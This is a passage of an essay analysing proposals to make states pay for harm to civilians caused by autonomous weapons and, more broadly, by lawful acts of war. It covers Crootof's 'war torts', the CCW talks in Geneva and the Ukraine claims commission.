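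Crootof also cites American legislation, which since 1918 has provided for payments for damage caused by forces abroad, and the *ex gratia* payments many states make, which are voluntary and admit no liability. Abraham (2019), in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs*, stresses that states have complete discretion over *ex gratia* payments and do not intend them to repair a wrong. States may accept these payments because they are discretionary. Crootof's best example is NATO's agreement on the status of forces, a binding treaty under which civilians in a host country can claim damages for torts by visiting troops. But allies have leverage that civilians on the other side of a war lack, because an ally can refuse to host troops whose government won't pay for the damage they do.

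### Courts, plaintiffs and the environmental precedent

Crootof would prefer to start with a broad framework treaty on autonomous weapons, to which states could add more specialised protocols. A protocol on liability would at least restate the law of state responsibility. It could also require each member to create liability in its own courts, which might mean waiving the immunity that normally protects states from being sued there.

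More ambitiously, states could set up a special tribunal. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states concerned consent, and by April 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in general. China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Crootof thinks states might be more willing to accept a tribunal limited to autonomous weapons, because it would not expose them to other kinds of lawsuits.

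Strict liability would also depend on someone bringing a claim. A government may drop a strong case for political reasons, and the families of the dead rarely have the means to sue a foreign state. Zigane explains that any state may invoke the responsibility of a state that breaks the fundamental rules of IHL, because states owe compliance with those rules to the international community as a whole. But alliances and the arms trade make governments reluctant to act against one another. Crootof therefore proposes appointing "International Representative Plaintiffs", independent officials who, much like prosecutors, would decide which cases to bring on behalf of the victims. States and individuals could petition them.

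This is a good solution for the victims, but the states that would have to join the tribunal would be harder to persuade, because they could no longer count on diplomacy to keep a case out of court.

A country could also act alone by giving its courts jurisdiction over such claims from anywhere in the world. Crootof considers this worse than a treaty because the courts would be judging foreign governments and could disrupt their own country's foreign policy.

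A similar approach has had little success in environmental law, where lawyers have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border pollution, but few have entered into force. Crootof replies that the alternative in environmental law is no liability, so states lose nothing by waiting. After a massacre by an autonomous weapon, she expects a public outcry and pressure to stretch criminal law so that somebody can be held liable, "much as occurred at Nuremberg". States that want to avoid this have a reason to create tort liability first.

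Crootof's main example is evidence against her prediction, since the outcry after Flight 655 led to no prosecution of the crew. The judges at Nuremberg were trying the leaders of a defeated country, and an undefeated state can usually protect its officers. A government might even prefer to let an operator be punished rather than accept a permanent duty to pay. Her prediction is more plausible for weak states, but her argument depends on it holding for strong ones, which field most of the weapons.

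### An accident that breaks no rule

Crootof says that, as a matter of doctrine, her proposal "requires only clarifying the applicability of existing law". States are already responsible for serious violations by their forces, and she would attribute a weapon's actions to the state that fields it, whether the weapon is compared to a rifle or a soldier. But state responsibility also requires a breach of international law, and an unforeseeable accident may not be a breach.

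In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) examines the problem through a hypothetical military base near a front line, guarded by an automated system that looks for armed people who come too close and ignore warnings. One night, civilians flee a nearby village, carrying machetes to protect themselves from the fighters pursuing them. The system flags them as a possible threat, and they keep coming despite lights and audio warnings. In one version, human sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the system to fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval.

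Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that the commander broke no rule if he took every feasible precaution before giving the order. The principle of distinction forbids directing attacks at civilians, and on this reading an honest and reasonable mistake does not count as doing so. The evidence for this reading is modest. In 2005 the commission that decided claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia looked for an intention to target civilians, or other unlawful conduct, before holding Eritrea responsible for damage from shelling. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also read the rule as requiring intent. Other scholars think that the rule is objective and that even a reasonable mistake breaches it.

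When the system fires on its own, Pacholska does find a breach, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. The wrongful act is the commander's decision to use such a system, and the state is responsible for its commanders. On this reasoning, the villagers' families have a claim under existing law and don't need strict liability.

The reasoning applies less clearly to Crootof's hard case, in which a weapon passes its tests, an officer uses it in the conditions it was tested for, and it malfunctions anyway. Pacholska thinks it would be unfair to bring that officer before a military court. She proposes changing the law to treat a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state, so that its conduct would count as the state's own. That would solve a problem of attribution, but the victims' difficulty is the lack of a breach. If the rule forbids only intentional attacks on civilians,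 a machine without intentions can't break it, no matter whose agent it is.

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states, but this too is about attribution. A state can act only through human beings, so for a weapon that works alone once switched on, Boutin looks to the people who decided to deploy it and set the limits of its attacks. She accepts that a state is not responsible for damage it causes without violating international law, and that strict liability for military AI would require new rules.

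Boutin does find breaches beyond the battlefield. States must ensure respect for IHL while they develop and buy weapons, and parties to Additional Protocol I must review the legality of new ones. A state that buys a torpedo system without testing it for compliance therefore breaches its obligations before the weapon kills anyone, and the supplier's trade secrets are no excuse. The ministry that never asked whether the system could recognise a liner would be in breach. But a state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused, so the families would have to show that a proper test would have prevented the sinking. Crootof wanted strict liability partly to spare them that kind of proof.

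Ordinary state responsibility thus covers many accidents with autonomous weapons, but perhaps not those in which everyone was careful. Strict liability doesn't cover those either if it applies only to violations of international law. Crootof's argument about ultrahazardous activities supports making states pay for such accidents whether or not they broke the law, but her 2016 definition of a war tort requires a violation.

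Abraham, who cites Crootof, objects to liability for ultrahazardous activity because it ignores whether the loss was a wrong. He would let civilians sue in national courts, but only for losses that a state inflicted in breach of IHL. His objection overlooks that Crootof's definition requires a violation, though it fairly describes where her reasoning leads. To compensate victims of faultless accidents reliably, states would have to agree that any attack on civilians by an autonomous weapon is itself a breach, or drop the requirement of a breach, as Crootof did in 2022. Either change would go well beyond clarifying existing law.

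### The talks in Geneva

Boutin suggests that governments debate strict liability at the annual meetings of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they discuss autonomous weapons. So far, governments have restated the general rule in these talks. The 2022 report of their expert group, which Pacholska quotes, says that "every internationally wrongful act of a state" entails that state's responsibility, including acts that involve autonomous weapons. This rule requires a wrongful act, so it doesn't help the victims of an accident in which no state breached international law.

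In 2023 governments asked the expert group to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the resulting work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group adopted its final report on 4 September (EJIL:Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report omitted some of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

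Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 parties at the conference that followed in November reached only a minimal consensus and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Crootof's liability protocol would need the consent of the governments that field autonomous weapons, and those governments would be the first to have to pay under it.

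## The later argument about lawful harm to civilians

In October 2022 Crootof published a second article called *War Torts*, which drops the requirement of a violation. Here a war tort is civilian harm in armed conflict for which the responsible state must pay, whether or not the act that caused it was lawful. In 2016 she was worried about the accountability gap that appeared when a machine broke the law and no person was guilty, but in 2022 she locates the gap in IHL itself, which allows armies to kill some civilians and gives the survivors no claim against anyone. She calls this the "actual" gap, and also uses the word in the title of *AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap*, a 2022 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

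### What civilians can claim now

Crootof (2022), in *The Case for War Torts*, identifies two kinds of lawful harm. One is incidental harm, like the deaths of the bus passengers on the supply bridge. The other is accidental harm, caused when an attack goes wrong through a mistake or malfunction. IHL excuses an honest mistake that a reasonable person could have made, and Crootof thinks many such mistakes happen in war.

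In Crootof's account, the rules meant to prevent accidents require little. A state reviewing a new weapon asks only whether its forces could use it lawfully, and the weapon need not meet any safety standard. Attackers must take feasible precautions, but lawyers rarely apply this duty to mistakes. The US military's manual on the law of war says that "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself violate this duty. On that view, when the artillery officer misread his map and shelled a village, perhaps neither he nor his state breached the duty.

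Victims of unlawful attacks are often no better off. Crootof points out that governments regularly give up their citizens' claims in peace treaties. A government that does collect reparations doesn't have to pass them on to victims. It may spend them on schools and hospitals, which does little for someone who needs a prosthetic leg. Criminal courts are not designed to compensate anyone. By Crootof's count, the ICC had ordered reparations in three cases, and only the order against Ahmad al-Mahdi required individual payments meant to cover the actual loss. He couldn't afford them, so a trust fund that relies largely on donations had to cover them.

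An obvious objection to calling all this an accountability gap is that if the attack on the bridge was lawful, nobody did anything wrong, so there is nothing to be held accountable for. Crootof answers that tort law within states already attaches a duty to pay to some lawful acts. For example, a government that lawfully takes a farmer's land for a railway owes him its value. The bus passengers' families arguably have a better case than the farmer, because he at least benefits from the railway. But this is an argument about who should bear a loss. Calling it a "gap" suggests that somebody is escaping justice, which was true of some of the cases in 2016 but isn't true of the bridge.

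### What military AI adds

The argument does not depend on AI. The 2022 gap includes both an autonomous torpedo and Heller's example of a normally reliable cruise missile that goes astray. Crootof attributes the growing burden on civilians to two broader trends, the move of fighting into cities and states' use of weapons that reduce the risk to their own troops.

In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI* (April 2024), Crootof wrote that AI may increase both accidental and incidental harm to civilians. The increase in accidents follows from what she said in 2016 about complex machines. She doesn't explain why incidental harm would rise, but faster targeting could raise it. Suppose an army's staff find ten targets a day, and each strike is expected to kill one civilian, which is proportionate. If software finds fifty targets a day, expected deaths rise from ten to fifty, and every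 strike is as lawful as before, because the proportionality test weighs the harm from each attack separately. If the software also picked better moments to strike and cut expected deaths to one for every ten strikes, the total would be five a day, fewer than before the software.

Most of the 2024 post is about preventing harm before anyone deploys a weapon. Crootof wrote it while at DARPA, where programme managers decide which problems to fund, how to define success and which designs to keep. No law makes them liable for what later happens with the technology, and she thinks none should, but she wanted them to feel morally accountable. She was helping to build a process in which advisers would ask them how someone might misuse a technology, what could make it malfunction and who would bear the risks.

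Her best example is a DARPA programme on urban reconnaissance. An ethics working group recommended a more transparent system with a more intuitive interface that would bias the operator less. The designers welcomed the recommendations as good engineering, and the changes gave operators more information and more options. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case described by someone working at the agency, and it doesn't show how many accidents the changes would prevent.

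Crootof still thinks accidents will happen however carefully people design weapons, so she wants compensation as well. She still opposes punishing negligent commanders and procurement officials, partly because it would not address all unintended harm. That objection is much stronger when applied to the wider gap, because even making negligence a war crime would not help the people on the bridge, where the air force was careful.

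### The two definitions compared

The table applies both definitions to four attacks.

| Attack | War crime? | War tort in the 2016 sense? | War tort in the 2022 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers deliberately massacre villagers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer shells a battery, knowing that his guns may well hit the village beside it | Yes, on Crootof's reading of "wilfully" | Yes | Yes |
| An autonomous torpedo system sinks a liner through an error nobody could have foreseen | No | Only if the sinking breaches IHL, as Crootof assumed | Yes |
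| A proportionate strike on a bridge kills bus passengers | No | No | Yes |

Under the new definition, in the third row, the families of the people on the liner only have to show that the state's weapon killed their relatives, not that IHL was breached. Because one rule covers every weapon, states also lose the incentive the 2016 scheme gave them to send a more dangerous crewed ship instead of a machine, and nobody has to decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous.

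The 2022 definition is narrower in one respect, because it covers only harm to civilians. Captain Wirz's victims, for example, were captured soldiers. A state that starved its prisoners of war today would commit a war tort under the 2016 definition, but apparently not under the 2022 one. Crootof says an act may be a war crime, a war tort, both or neither, and murdering a prisoner of war now seems to be a war crime but not a war tort. The prisoner's country could still claim reparations under the law of state responsibility, which she wants to keep alongside the new regime.

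The bottom row makes the 2022 proposal politically difficult. The 2016 proposal covered accidents with one class of weapon, which were supposed to be rare, whereas the 2022 proposal would make every state pay for the ordinary consequences of fighting. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) estimates that more than 400,000 civilians were killed directly in the wars that the United States and its allies fought after 9/11. The settlement for Iran Air Flight 655 came to roughly $200,000 for each person on board. At that rate, compensation for the deaths would cost about $80 billion, not counting injuries or ruined houses. The United States and its allies would not owe all of it, since other parties to those wars killed civilians too, but even a small share would far exceed the American payments in Afghanistan and Iraq up to 2007.

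On the other hand, the new version would require states to admit less, because a body applying the 2022 definition could order payment without deciding whether anyone broke the law. If Crootof is right that governments mind the blame more than the money, they might find the wider scheme easier to accept. Governments that fight often are less likely to be persuaded, because they would have to pay large sums.

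### Designing the regime

In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) sets out the decisions states would face in creating a regime for war torts as she defined them in 2022. They would have to decide who can claim and against whom, where claims are brought, what harm counts, what standards of liability and causation apply, and what defences and remedies are available. Her overriding aim is to make compensation for victims more likely. In *The Case for War Torts*, she says she has hesitated to make specific recommendations because each choice involves difficult political trade-offs.

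Crootof considers international tribunals, claims commissions, victims' funds, domestic courts and hybrids as forums for claims. A tribunal could investigate the attack on the bridge, hold a particular state responsible and fit the award to each family's loss, but it would be slow. A claims commission would work more like an insurer, paying faster and with less argument. Crootof suggests, based on the fund for victims of the 9/11 attacks, that one institution could offer both. Families who needed money soon could go to the commission, and those who wanted to know what happened could sue. She also suggests requiring states to set up their own procedures, with the international body deferring to those that work, as the International Criminal Court defers to national courts.

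The standard of liability is less open than the list implies. A negligence rule would compensate the map-reading officer's victims but not the bus passengers' families, because the air force had taken care by watching the bridge for a week. Only strict liability covers both groups. States might well prefer negligence, which would still cover some harm that IHL permits, but it is difficult to prove, which was one reason Crootof argued against it in 2016.

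Causation and harm raise similar problems. If two armies shell the same street and nobody can tell whose shell hit a house, an ordinary court might dismiss the claim, while a commission could divide the cost between them. If a strike on a power station shuts down a hospital and a patient dies three days later, a narrow rule would leave her family without compensation, but a rule broad enough to cover her death might make the state liable for most of the suffering in a war.

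Under the 2022 article's proposal, states would pay, but rebel groups also kill many civilians and often have little money. Their victims would need a fund financed by others.

### Other proposals to pay for lawful harm

Crootof was not the first to propose compensating lawful harm. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, questions why a state that kills another country's civilians as collateral damage should be considered to have violated no right and to owe no remedy. He also objects to how claims are brought. Human rights law and investment law let the injured party bring the claim and receive the money, so a foreign company that loses a factory may be able to sue the government responsible, while a widow whose husband died in an air strike has to rely on her own government.

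As his title indicates, Reisman is concerned with elective conflicts, the ones a state chooses to fight. Crootof would cover all armed conflicts, so Ukraine, whose war she uses to make her case, would owe compensation for Russian civilians it killed lawfully while defending itself. Limiting liability to elective wars avoids this awkward result, but someone must then decide which wars were elective, and few governments will say that theirs was. The limit also excludes civilians harmed in other wars, whose losses are just as great.

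In *Avoid or compensate?* (2009), Ronen examined how a "quasi-strict" liability rule for incidental harm would affect the conduct of the parties to a conflict, and warned that it would probably disrupt the balance of power and interests in the existing law. Attackers currently have no legal duty to pay for proportionate harm, so imposing one would give them a new reason to wait until civilians are out of the way. The worry that damages put a price on wrongdoing has little force here, because the law already permits this harm without compensation.

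The defender's incentives are more troubling, because if the attacker must pay for every civilian it kills, a ruthless defender has one more reason to put rocket launchers beside a school. A compensation scheme could charge part of the bill to a defender that put its own civilians in danger. That would work against a solvent state but not against an armed group with no assets, so in a war between the two, the state would pay nearly everything. Families shouldn't lose their compensation because of where someone else put a launcher, which is an argument for paying them from a common fund first and dividing the bill afterwards.

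Another approach drops liability altogether. Advocates of amends, as summarised by the Nuhanovic Foundation, argue for payments for lawful harm on the basis of the needs of civilians, the military and the soldiers involved. Armed forces can adopt this practice without a treaty or a court. *Designing Amends for Lawful Civilian Casualties* cites the US bombing of an Afghan hospital in Kunduz in 2015. The Pentagon announced within days that it would compensate the families, and the following April it said that the bombing was not a war crime. The article notes that US presidents reserve direct apologies for exceptional cases.

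Amends also depend on a government's continued interest in making them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that the department had not fully implemented any of the plan's eleven objectives, according to Lawfare. That record makes Crootof's insistence on a legal duty look sensible, but it also suggests that getting the United States to accept one would be hard.

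Donilon and colleagues propose a middle course, in which states would compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations. Their model is American law, which for eighty years has required employers or the government to provide workers' compensation when civilian contractors are hurt or killed by the hazards of war. A contractor's family doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law of war, and under this plan neither would the bus passengers' families. Crootof had already mentioned workers' compensation as a possible model for an international institution. A single legislature can create a national programme without waiting for rival states to agree, but the programme would help only the victims of states that adopted it, and a legislature could repeal it.

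Donilon and colleagues also expect the payments to make the true costs of war visible. Crootof makes a similar argument for central reporting of civilian harm, which would give armed forces information to learn from. She cites the journalist Azmat Khan's finding that the same failures of intelligence and surveillance recurred in American operations in the Middle East. This information may be a more dependable benefit than the financial incentive, because a defence ministry can absorb the cost of a claim but would find it harder to explain to a parliament why the same kind of faulty strike had led to forty claims.

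In 2019, Abraham wanted national courts to compensate only losses from breaches of IHL. In *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024), Abraham argues that neither legal theory nor doctrine requires the near-blanket immunity that states enjoy from tort claims in war, and that the policy considerations on which it rests are inadequate. If this is right, civilians could make some progress through ordinary courts before any new institution exists, though a court would still have to be willing to hear their claims.

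### The claims commission for Ukraine

In December 2022, Crootof thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine might create the political will for a permanent institution. The UN General Assembly had just recognised that Russia must make reparation and recommended a register of damage, and governments were discussing what to do with roughly $300 billion in frozen Russian assets. She welcomed the proposed claims commission for Ukraine but objected that a one-off body would leave less politically popular victims elsewhere with nothing.

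On 16 December 2025, states signed a convention in The Hague to establish the one-off commission for Ukraine, according to Klimka's report on Lithuania's ratification, *Seimas ratifikavo konvenciją dėl Tarptautinės paraiškų dėl Ukrainos nagrinėjimo komisijos įsteigimo* (2026). The commission will decide claims submitted through the register of damage, which began accepting several new categories in August and September 2026, including claims from individuals who lost their jobs. Forty countries had signed the convention by then, according to h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026).

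The convention needs 25 ratifications to enter into force. According to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026), it had ten by 1 October 2026, including the European Union's, and about ten more countries had told Ukraine that they planned to ratify soon. Those would bring the total to about 20.

The commission also doesn't need Crootof's wider principle, because Russia's invasion was itself unlawful. Russia can therefore owe reparation for a Ukrainian family killed beside an army depot even if the strike was proportionate. The existing law of state responsibility gives some victims a route to compensation for strikes that IHL permits, but only when the attacker's whole war was illegal. A Russian civilian killed by a lawful Ukrainian strike would therefore not be covered.

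Crootof's own history of war crimes law gives some reason to hope that a one-off commission could lead to a permanent one, since special tribunals came before the permanent International Criminal Court. Later negotiators could learn from a commission that processes many claims what evidence to ask for and how much to pay. But the wait may be long, since more than half a century passed between Nuremberg and the creation of the court.
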